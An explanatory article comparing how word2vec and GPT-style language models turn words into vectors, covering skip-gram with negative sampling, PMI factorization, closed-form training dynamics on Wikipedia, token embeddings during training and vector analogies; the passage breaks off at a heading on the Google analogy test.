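# Concepts in word2vec and in large language models

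## How a word becomes a vector in word2vec and in a language model

Word2vec is a method for turning words into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published it in 2013, together with free software. It uses a large body of text, with no dictionary or labelled examples, to learn which words tend to appear near each other. Each word gets one fixed vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, which places it at a point in a space with one dimension per number. Words with related meanings end up near one another in this space, and some relations appear as roughly the same step from one point to another, such as the step from a country to its capital.

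Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also turn words into vectors. A GPT-style language model splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To do so, it computes a new vector for each token at each of its many layers. These vectors, called hidden states, depend on the preceding text. Word2vec gives the word "spring" a single vector, while a language model gives it different vectors after a sentence about mattresses and after a sentence about April.

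### Similar surroundings, similar meanings

Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth described this pattern in the 1950s, and both methods rely on it. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), illustrates it with the word "ongchoi", which means water spinach. Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves, will think of spinach and chard and guess that it is a leafy green.

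The plainest way to make a vector out of this is to count. For each word, record how often every other word occurs within, say, four words of it. Jurafsky and Martin give such counts from Wikipedia for the neighbours "pie", "data" and "computer". They are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The numbers for "information" are about twice those for "digital", so the two points lie far apart, although the proportions are much alike. Cosine similarity removes this effect of length. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

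$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The dot product $a\cdot b$ multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results, and $|a|$ is the length of $a$. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996, and the cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018.

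Vectors of raw counts are unwieldy because they are as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros. Latent semantic analysis, from 1990, compressed a table of words and documents into about 300 numbers per word. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word, and it learned a short vector for each word as part of the task. Word2vec and GPT both descend from that idea, but the early networks were slow to train. In the first word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote that they knew of none trained on more than a few hundred million words. They removed the network's hidden layer, which took most of the computation, and could then train on billions of words.

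That paper dates from January 2013, and Google released the software in July. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, October 2013) added a faster training method and a way to treat a name such as "Air Canada" as one vocabulary item. GloVe, a Stanford method from 2014, fits word vectors to co-occurrence counts (how often two words appear near each other) from the whole text. People often mistakenly date word2vec to that year. Facebook's fastText, from 2017, builds a word's vector from short pieces of its spelling, so it can produce vectors even for words that were not in the training text.

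ELMo and BERT, both from 2018, replaced the single vector per word with one for each occurrence, computed from the words on both sides. OpenAI's first GPT, also from 2018, uses only the words to the left. AI Engineer's *transformers and attention* dates GPT to June and BERT to October. In *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026) collected 149 papers that introduced or improved word embedding methods. The number of papers per year peaked in 2020 and then fell, which they attribute to word vectors becoming a standard part of larger models.

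### Skip-gram and negative sampling

Word2vec comes in two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Skip-gram, which people often mean when they say word2vec, predicts the neighbours from the word in the centre.

In the text "a strong cup of coffee with milk", a window of two words on each side of "coffee" gives the training pairs coffee–cup, coffee–of, coffee–with and coffee–milk. The program picks the window's width at random for each centre word, up to a maximum (ten words in the January paper's comparisons), so close neighbours form more pairs than distant ones.

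The model stores two vectors for every word $w$: an input vector $v_w$, for when the word is at the centre, and an output vector $v'_w$, for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding the neighbour $w_O$ near the centre word $w_I$ is then

$$p(w_O\mid w_I)=\frac{\exp(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I})}{\sum_{w=1}^{W}\exp(v'_w\cdot v_{w_I})}$$

A larger dot product means a higher probability. The sum over all $W$ words in the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is the softmax. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the average logarithm of $p$ over all the pairs in the text.

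The original papers do not explain why a word needs two vectors, but *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) gives a reason. A word rarely occurs next to itself, so "dog" should have a low probability as a neighbour of "dog". If the word had only one vector $v$, then $v\cdot v$ would have to be low, but $v\cdot v$ is the squared length of the vector and cannot be negative.

The softmax is expensive because of its denominator. Vocabularies run from a hundred thousand to ten million words, and each training pair would need a dot product for every one of them. Negative sampling, the faster method of the October paper, swaps this for a yes-or-no task: to tell a pair that occurs in the text from a pair that the program has put together at random. For each real pair, the program draws $k$ random words $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and adjusts the vectors to raise

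$$\log\sigma(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-v'_{w_i}\cdot v_{w_I}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma(v'\cdot v)$ serves as the estimated probability that a pair is real. Goldberg and Levy point out that training needs the random pairs because without them the model could score perfectly by giving all words the same vector, long enough for every dot product to reach about 40.

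Mikolov and colleagues found that two to five random words per real pair can be enough for a large text, and that five to twenty help with a small one. They drew each word with a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so rare words make up a larger share of the draws than of the text. If a text had only two distinct words, one making up 99% of it and the other 1%, the rarer word would get about 3% of the draws.

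*word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) derives the equations used in this example of one update. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, the real pair is "coffee" and "cup", the one random word is "treaty", and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.1. The dot product of "coffee" and "cup" is 0 at first, so the model gives the pair a probability of $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The right answer is 1, so the error, which is the probability minus the right answer, is −0.5. The dot product of "coffee" and "treaty" is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The right answer for this pair is 0, so the error is +0.73. The output vectors of "cup" and "treaty" then each move by −0.1 times their error times the input vector of "coffee". The input vector of "coffee" moves by −0.1 times the sum of the two output vectors, each multiplied by its error.

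| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "coffee", input | (1, 0) | (0.93, 0.05) |
| "cup", output | (0, 1) | (0.05, 1) |
| "treaty", output | (1, 0) | (0.93, 0) |

The probability for "cup" has risen from 0.50 to 0.52, and the probability for "treaty" has dropped from 0.73 to 0.70. Real training takes many smaller steps. In the January paper, the learning rate started at 0.025 and shrank towards zero.

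"Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup", "milk" and "drink", so training pulls their input vectors towards the same output vectors. This makes the two input vectors similar, although no step of the procedure compares them. Two words can therefore have similar vectors even if they seldom appear in the same sentence. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "wrote", which appears near "book" and "poem" but shares its typical neighbours with "said".

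That account is informal, as Goldberg and Levy acknowledged in 2014. They asked why the method produces good word vectors and answered, "We don't really know." *Statistical embedding* (2021), a survey written for statisticians, still calls skip-gram with negative sampling slightly heuristic, because the training objective changes along the way and the power 3/4 was chosen by trial and error. A more exact account, which treats word2vec as a factorization of co-occurrence counts, appeared later in 2014.

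Some settings affect which similarities the vectors capture. In one experiment that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side, and "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood" when it was five. Deleting some occurrences of very common words has a similar effect to widening the window. Mikolov and colleagues deleted them at random, at a rate that rises with frequency, so that a word making up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. This makes training two to ten times faster. Goldberg and Levy noticed that because the deletion comes before the program forms its windows, the windows reach further into the original sentence and the similarities become more topical.

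### Principal components

After training, users commonly keep the input vectors and discard the output vectors, though some add the two together. The result is a table with one row per word and hundreds of columns, and no single column has a clear meaning. Cosine similarity measures how close two rows are. Researchers often use principal components to see the relations among many words at once.

The calculation starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one, which centres the points on zero. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points have the greatest variance. The second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. For the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first component is the diagonal through the first two points and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is the other diagonal,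 which accounts for the remaining 10%.

Mikolov and colleagues used the first two principal components to plot the 1,000-dimensional vectors of countries and their capitals in two dimensions. Two words that are close together in the plot may be far apart in the 998 dimensions it leaves out, so the share of the variance that the two components capture matters as much as the plot.

### A sentence inside a language model

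A language model's first step is the same as word2vec's. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with the words "thanks for all the" in *Transformers*, a chapter on the type of network that GPT-style models use. The software first replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, here 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model then copies the rows with those numbers, called token embeddings, from a table. Rong shows that in skip-gram, what looks like a layer of the network only copies the centre word's row from a table. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes the token embeddings as the model's lexicon.

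The sizes are also comparable. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 50,257 tokens and a vector of 12,288 numbers for each, according to the course notes *Transformers* on Zhuoran Yang's website. That makes about 618 million numbers. The October word2vec paper describes vectors of 300 numbers for 692,000 words, which makes about 208 million numbers, and the output vectors add as many again.

In word2vec, a word's row in the table is its final vector, whereas a language model processes the row further. In the simplest design, the model first adds a second vector for the token's position, because the table holds no information about word order. The sum then goes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with two main parts.

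The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$, or to itself, depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad j\le i$$

where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The model adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a further matrix fits the result to the width of the main vector. Each layer contains several of these units, or heads, with matrices of their own, so that one head can link a verb to its subject while another does something else.

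The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. It receives nothing from other tokens except what attention has already brought in. Both parts add their output to the vector that was there before. Apart from a rescaling step ahead of each part, a whole layer comes down to two additions:

$$x'_i=x_i+\text{attention}(x_1,\dots,x_i),\qquad h_i=x'_i+\text{feedforward}(x'_i)$$

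The result $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at that layer, and the next layer takes it as its input.

Because the sum over $j$ stops at $i$, a hidden state cannot depend on anything that comes later in the text. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". A reader learns from the last word that "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. In a GPT-style model, the hidden states at "it" are identical in both sentences at every layer, and the hidden states can differ only at the last word. BERT also uses later words, so its vectors for "it" can differ.

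At the end of the stack the model turns the hidden state of the last token into a prediction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector that the layers have computed from it, and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding of token $y$, a fixed vector from a table at the output. This is the skip-gram softmax again, with $\lambda(x)$ in place of the centre word's input vector and $\gamma(y)$ in place of the neighbour's output vector. But $\lambda(x)$ can reflect everything in the preceding text, order included, while skip-gram has only the centre word's row to go on. The targets differ too. Skip-gram predicts any word within the window, on either side, and a language model predicts exactly the next token.

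That training target affects what the hidden states represent. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the vector at a position mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next token in the highest layers. A researcher who wants the model's vector for "coffee" therefore has to choose a layer. Many models use a single table for both embedding and unembedding. Goldberg and Levy's argument for two tables is weaker here, because the layers in between can turn the vector for "dog" into one that makes a second "dog" unlikely.

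### Three meanings of "concept"

Researchers who write about concepts in these models may mean a point, a direction or a cloud of points.

In the simplest case, a concept is a point, given by a word's vector. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that skip-gram could "automatically organize concepts", where the concepts were the names of countries and capitals. The closest equivalent in a language model is the token embedding, if the word is a single token.

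A direction represents a property that words can share or differ in. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes how to find one from pairs of words that differ in only one respect. "Men" minus "women" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", and this shared difference, or relation offset, represents gender. Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. A probe can detect, for example, whether the next words will be in French, and its weights form the direction. A direction can represent degrees of a property, and the property can be one that no single word names.

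The idea that language models represent high-level concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reviews several attempts to prove or explain it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that it is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. This difference matters because the softmax computes predictions from the dot products between input and output vectors. If one coordinate is multiplied by ten in all the output vectors and divided by ten in all the input vectors, those dot products and the predictions stay the same, but the angles among the input vectors change. The model's predictions alone therefore don't determine the cosine between two word vectors, which depends partly on the scales that training happened to produce.

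In a language model, the many occurrences of a word form a cloud of points. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) takes the hidden states of one word, at one layer, across many contexts, and treats the set as the concept. It also measures how far and in which direction a context moves a word from its position in a neutral sentence. Plots of these movements on three principal components, for Ministral3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, show no single dominant direction. Word2vec has no such movements because all occurrences of a word share one point.

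## The concepts word2vec learns from Wikipedia

The only properties of a text that affect word2vec's training objective are how often each word occurs and how often each pair of words occurs within a window. It should therefore be possible to calculate from these counts which concepts the vectors will contain. Researchers solved this problem for vectors of unlimited length in 2014. In 2025, researchers found a close approximation for vectors of realistic length, which they tested on Wikipedia.

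### Pointwise mutual information

Early in 2014, Levy and Goldberg wrote that they didn't know why word2vec produces good vectors. By the end of the year, they had part of an answer. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, they asked which dot product is best for a single pair of words if training can set it independently of the dot products for all other pairs.

Suppose a text yields a million training pairs, with "coffee" as the centre word in 1,000 of them and "cup" as the neighbour in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would form about 2 pairs, but suppose they form 6. The program also draws one random word for each real pair, so it pairs "coffee" with "cup" at random about twice (ignoring the power 3/4). So 6 of the 8 examples are real, and the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 0.75. The function $\sigma$ gives 0.75 when the dot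 product is 1.10, which is the natural logarithm of 3, the ratio of the 6 actual pairs to the 2 expected by chance.

In general, for a word $w$, a neighbour $c$ and $k$ random words per real pair, the best dot product is

$$v_w\cdot v'_c=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}-\log k$$

where $P(w,c)$ is the share of all pairs that consist of $w$ and $c$, and $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ are the shares that contain each of them. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Church and Hanks had introduced to language processing in 1990. It is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, positive for words that do so more often and negative for words that do so less often. If every dot product could take its best value, multiplying word2vec's two tables of vectors would reproduce the table of PMI values, lowered by $\log k$. In this sense word2vec factorizes the PMI table, although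 it never builds one.

Real vectors are too short for every dot product to take its best value. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a PMI table of 100 million entries, while two sets of 200-number vectors hold only 4 million numbers. Changing one vector changes its dot products with thousands of words, so training produces a compromise. Levy and Goldberg showed that errors on frequent pairs add more to the loss than errors on rare ones, but this doesn't give a formula for the best compromise, and finding it exactly is computationally hard.

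The standard way to compress such a table is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the compressed version with the smallest total squared error, giving every entry the same weight. SVD can't be applied directly to the PMI table because most pairs of words never occur together, and their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg first replaced all negative entries with zero, then compressed the resulting table, which is called positive PMI.

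Word2vec itself handles pairs that never occur well. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), Levy, Goldberg and Dagan explained that a dot product of −5 already gives a probability below 1%, and because $\sigma$ flattens out, moving it further towards minus infinity gains almost nothing.

The 2014 experiments, on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, also gave a reason to doubt that the optimum with unlimited dimensions explains why word2vec's vectors are good. With one random word per real pair, the uncompressed positive PMI table came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of word2vec's objective, while word2vec with 1,000 dimensions missed it by 7.4%. Yet word2vec got 59% of a set of grammatical analogies right, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", compared with 44.5% for the uncompressed table and 44.8% for the compressed one.

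### A table without infinities

Compressing the PMI table approximates the exact solution for vectors of unlimited dimension. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) instead approximates word2vec's objective, then solves that approximation exactly for vectors of limited dimension.

Their theory gives each word $i$ one vector $w_i$ instead of two. It also replaces the logarithms in the objective with parabolas that match them closely when dot products are small. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $x$ is their dot product, the pair's contribution to the error that training reduces is

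$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)$$

The first part comes from real pairs and the second from random ones. The sum is a parabola in $x$, and its lowest point is the pair's entry in a new table, $M^*$:

$$M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The numerator is how often the two words occur together minus how often they would by chance. The denominator is the average of those two frequencies. For a pair that occurs together three times as often as by chance, the ratio is $(3-1)/2=1.0$. For a pair that never occurs together, it is $(0-1)/0.5=-2$.

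| Frequency of the pair, relative to chance | PMI | $M^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| One third | −1.10 | −1.0 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 1.96 |

PMI and $M^*$ nearly agree for mild associations but differ for extreme ones, because $M^*$ always stays between −2 and 2. The difference matters most for rare words. Suppose two words each occur in ten of the million pairs, and they occur together once by coincidence. That is 10,000 times the chance rate, so their PMI is 9.2, compared with 1.10 for "coffee" and "cup". Minimizing squared errors in PMI would therefore give far more weight to the coincidence than to the association between "coffee" and "cup". The corresponding entries in $M^*$ are 2.0 and 1.0.

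Frequent pairs count for more in word2vec's objective, although the program reduces their influence by deleting some occurrences of common words. Karkada and colleagues simplified the problem further by choosing weights that make every pair count equally. The total error is then, up to a constant, the sum of $(w_i\cdot w_j-M^*_{ij})^2$ over all pairs of words, and mathematicians have long known which short vectors minimize such a sum.

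### One concept at a time

The solution breaks $M^*$ down into patterns called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue, $\lambda$, measures its strength. Here is an invented $M^*$ for four words:

| | coffee | tea | treaty | senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1.4 | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| tea | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1 | −1 |
| treaty | −1 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
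| senate | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The strongest pattern, with an eigenvalue of 4, assigns ½ to "coffee" and "tea" and −½ to "treaty" and "senate". Its contribution to an entry is the product of the two words' numbers and the eigenvalue, which is 1 for coffee–tea and −1 for coffee–treaty. The rest of each entry comes from two weaker patterns, both with an eigenvalue of 0.8. One gives opposite signs to "coffee" and "tea", and the other gives opposite signs to "treaty" and "senate".

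If each word's vector has only one number, the best vectors contain only the strongest pattern. The model then separates drinks from politics but gives "coffee" and "tea" the same vector. With $d$ numbers per word, the best vectors contain the $d$ strongest patterns. Each pattern becomes a principal component of the word vectors, calculated without first subtracting the average vector.

The theory also predicts the order in which training finds the patterns. All the vectors start close to zero. Let $a$ be the strength of one pattern in the vectors, measured as the sum of the squares of all the words' coordinates along it. Its rate of growth is $a(\lambda-a)$, so it grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and levels off at $\lambda$. It reaches half its final strength at about

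$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lambda}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the strength it starts with. In the example, if every pattern starts at 0.0001, the drinks–politics pattern takes $\ln(40{,}000)/4\approx2.6$ units of time. The coffee–tea pattern takes $\ln(8{,}000)/0.8\approx11.2$, more than four times as long. At time 4, the first has reached over 99% of its final strength and the second 0.3%. Training therefore adds concepts in steps, strongest first, until the vectors have no dimensions left. Stopping early has much the same effect as using shorter vectors, since both leave out the weaker concepts.

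### Biography, government and geography

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec on the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They removed articles of fewer than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles and 2 billion words, and used the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary. Each vector had 200 numbers. They also trained the simplified version that the theory describes, and compressed the positive PMI table for comparison. The table below lists some of the words closest to several principal components. Where a similar component has a different rank in another method, that rank is in brackets.

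| Component of word2vec | word2vec | Simplified word2vec | Compressed positive PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank | tom, jones, david, frank | eric, cooper, jones, dennis |
| 2 | government, council, national | government, council, establishment | jones, dennis, eric, robinson |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface | bay, adjacent, located, north | government, establishment, foreign |
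| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive | offensive, combat, war (10) | deployed, force, combat |
| 12 | whilst, trained, skills | trained, whilst, skills (11) | piano, vocal, orchestra (14) |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker | doctor, bar, lives, disc | org, figure, standing, riding |

The first three components of word2vec correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. Component 11 is about warfare. These concepts depend on the text as well as the method. Wikipedia has many biographies, so a direction for people's names accounts for a large part of its co-occurrence table. A different collection of texts could have other leading concepts. Component 100 has no clear meaning in any of the three methods. The word vectors still include it, so a coordinate can help reproduce the counts without corresponding to a concept that people recognize.

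The researchers also scored the vectors on three benchmarks. The first tests analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The other two, MEN and WordSim353, measure how well the closeness of two words' vectors correlates with people's ratings of how related the words are.

| Vectors | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
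| Compressed $M^*$ | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Compressed positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Compressed PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The method in the third row does not train on word pairs. It counts words, fills in $M^*$ and compresses it, which takes about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It scores within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies. Positive PMI does about as well as the others on relatedness but much worse on analogies. The percentages are not comparable with those in other papers because the small vocabulary covers only 53% of the benchmark's word pairs.

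Karkada and colleagues argue that PMI does so badly because the error changes very little over a wide region around the unlimited optimum. Word2vec stops far from that optimum, so the compressed optimum is a poor approximation of what training produces.

The leading components also make up much of the relation offsets behind the analogies. Later work starts from $M^*$ and derives the circle that the months form.

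How much of this applies to ordinary word2vec depends on four assumptions. Two of them, that the vectors start very small and that every training step uses the whole text, seem harmless, because the formula predicted the growth of the components well even with ordinary starting values and small batches. The other two change the method itself, by replacing the logarithms with parabolas and by giving all pairs equal weight. Karkada and colleagues tested these changes separately on a smaller collection of 41 million words. The parabolas hardly changed how the components grew. Equal weights made the components grow in clean, separate steps, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix somewhat as they grow.

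The theory is also limited to models with one vector per word, and there is no known formula for the result with general weights. The argument for random starting values drops some terms that become small. The researchers expect that this argument can be made rigorous but have not proved it. They also did not train at the largest scales or compare their results with GloVe.

### Counting or predicting

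Before this theory, researchers had argued over whether methods that predict words, such as word2vec, are better than methods that count them. In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) compared 36 count models with 48 models made with word2vec's continuous bag-of-words version, all built from the same 2.8 billion words. They had long worked with count models and admitted to a "secret wish" to find that the enthusiasm for the new methods was hype.

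With the best settings for each task, the word2vec models beat the count models on 13 of 14 benchmarks and tied on the other. They scored 91% on a synonym test, compared with 76% for the count models, and 68% on analogies, compared with 49%. Word2vec was also less sensitive to a poor choice of settings. But Baroni and colleagues noted that an older set of vectors, also trained by prediction, did so badly that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used it instead of word2vec.

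Levy and colleagues attributed much of word2vec's lead over count models to details of the program that count models can also use, such as deleting common words and using the power 3/4 in the random draws. Adding only the power 3/4 to PMI improved scores by an average of more than three points per task. Once all the methods could use similar settings, none had a consistent advantage.

Compressing $M^*$ is a counting method, yet it nearly matches word2vec on the analogies where compressed positive PMI falls far behind. The choice of table made more difference in that comparison than whether the method counted or predicted, which supports the view that prediction itself is not what matters.

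### The table behind next-token prediction

Word2vec's table has a row and a column for each word, so it can only record facts about pairs of words. To describe what a GPT-style model learns, each column would have to stand for a whole stretch of preceding text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analyse such a table in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. An entry is 1 if the row's word ever follows the column's text in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. If 50 words in a 1,000-word vocabulary follow a text, those 50 get 0.95 and the others get −0.05.

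The table leaves out how often a word follows the text because, over very long training, the gap between the model's scores for words that do follow and words that never do keeps growing, while the other differences stay finite. The growing gap eventually determines the directions of the vectors. The word vectors (the unembeddings in a language model) and the vectors for the preceding texts then factorize the table, much as word2vec's vectors factorize their own table. SVD again breaks the table into patterns, and each pattern's singular value corresponds to the eigenvalue in word2vec.

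Zhao and Thrampoulidis first used a small artificial language of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by the name of a plant. The strongest pattern in the table separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned the distinctions in a similar order. It could distinguish animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, but learned finer properties, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200. Their theory predicts that the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the model should learn broad categories first.

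The results were less clear for natural text. The researchers took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from each of two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Single patterns mostly had no clear meaning. But each pattern gives a word a positive or negative sign, and words with the same signs on the five to seven strongest patterns often formed related groups, including months, numbers, proper names and past-tense verbs. Most groups were grammatical, which the researchers attribute to the small samples and to contexts of only two to six words.

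This is weaker evidence about real language models than Karkada and colleagues have about word2vec. The theory assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, but GPT-3's vectors are about a quarter of that length. It lets the vector for each text take any value, although a transformer has to compute it from the tokens. Its formula for learning times relies on squared error, which language models don't normally use in training.

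### Token embeddings during training

Real models provide more direct evidence, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points in training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, examined 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, two language models. At each checkpoint, they measured the distances between token embeddings and correlated those distances with people's ratings of word similarity. They did the same for the unembeddings.

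In Pythia, the correlation with one set of ratings nearly reached its final level within 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The correlations with grammatical categories, such as part of speech, peaked around 15% of the way through training and then settled slightly lower. Results for OLMo and for the unembeddings were mostly similar, although OLMo's embeddings continued to align with parts of speech.

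Two words can be similar, like "car" and "truck", or merely related, like "car" and "road". Token embeddings differ from word vectors in how well they represent each kind of closeness. By the end of training, the distances between Pythia's token embeddings had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings for similar pairs but only 0.21 with ratings for related pairs. For GloVe's word vectors, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. One possible reason is that a language model has to predict the word in an exact position, where "truck" can often replace "car" but "road" can't. A wide window favours words from the same topic, as the "Hogwarts" example showed. The later layers of a language model can also supply the topic from the rest of the text, so the token embedding doesn't have to contain as much information about it.

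Word frequency affects the embeddings throughout training. The 100 most common words settle first and lose all trace of their random starting positions, while rarer words keep some trace of theirs to the end. Words of similar frequency also keep moving closer together. The embeddings continue to change long after their broad organization is in place. After step 20,000, the pairs that moved toward each other most were rare technical nouns and their plurals.

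### The unembedding and the hidden states

The first categories appear in the unembedding even earlier. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed the unembeddings of three Pythia models through 32 checkpoints and found that they reorganize most between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2-7B showed a similar peak at 1% to 3%, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

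To find out what the unembedding learns at that point, He and colleagues trained linear probes to recognize 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. In the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% at the end of training. Probes could detect all 35 categories by step 1,000. From step 512 on, they did better than a test that used only properties such as a token's frequency and length. This timing is compatible with the peak at 15% that Papadimitriou and Prince found, because probes can detect a category long before the distances between words match it most closely.

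A model's hidden states can represent a distinction before its predictions reflect it. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a probe on the final hidden state could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. But the model still did no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", because the unembedding was not yet using the direction that encoded number. Studying only a model's predictions would therefore date the learning of this distinction too late.

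The timing depends partly on the training settings. He and colleagues trained small models, with 31 million parameters, that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Each fourfold increase in the unembedding's learning rate halved the number of steps its typical feature took to peak, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses hardly differed. They ran each setting only once, and the result may not hold for large models.

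Language models' predictions also progress from simple to complex during training. He and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chang and Bergen, which found that the models first match how often each word occurs, then roughly match how often one word follows another, and only later use more of the text. The second stage is closest to word2vec, which learns only from pairs of words. A full theory of the later stages would need a table with a dimension for every position in the text. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models can learn from such large tables because nearly all the entries are empty, but nobody has yet worked out the order in which models learn from them, as Karkada and colleagues did for word2vec.

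## King and queen, country and capital

Word2vec became famous for completing analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues used this example in the introduction to their January 2013 paper and judged their vectors mainly by how many such analogies the vectors could complete.

The method is the same for countries and capitals. Take the question "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" If the step from a country to its capital is always the same, then taking the step from Germany to Berlin, but starting at France, should lead to Paris:

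$$x=v_{\text{Berlin}}-v_{\text{Germany}}+v_{\text{France}}$$

The program computes $x$ and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $x$. For example, using invented vectors with three coordinates, Berlin minus Germany is (−1, 1, 2), and adding France gives $x=(-1,4,2)$.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 3, 0) | 0.87 |
| Paris | (1, 2, 2) | 0.80 |
| Berlin | (2, 1, 2) | 0.44 |
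| Madrid | (0, 0, 3) | 0.44 |
| Germany | (3, 0, 0) | −0.22 |

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question from the search. The closest remaining word is "Paris", the correct answer. Without this exclusion, the closest word is "France".

### The Google analogy test

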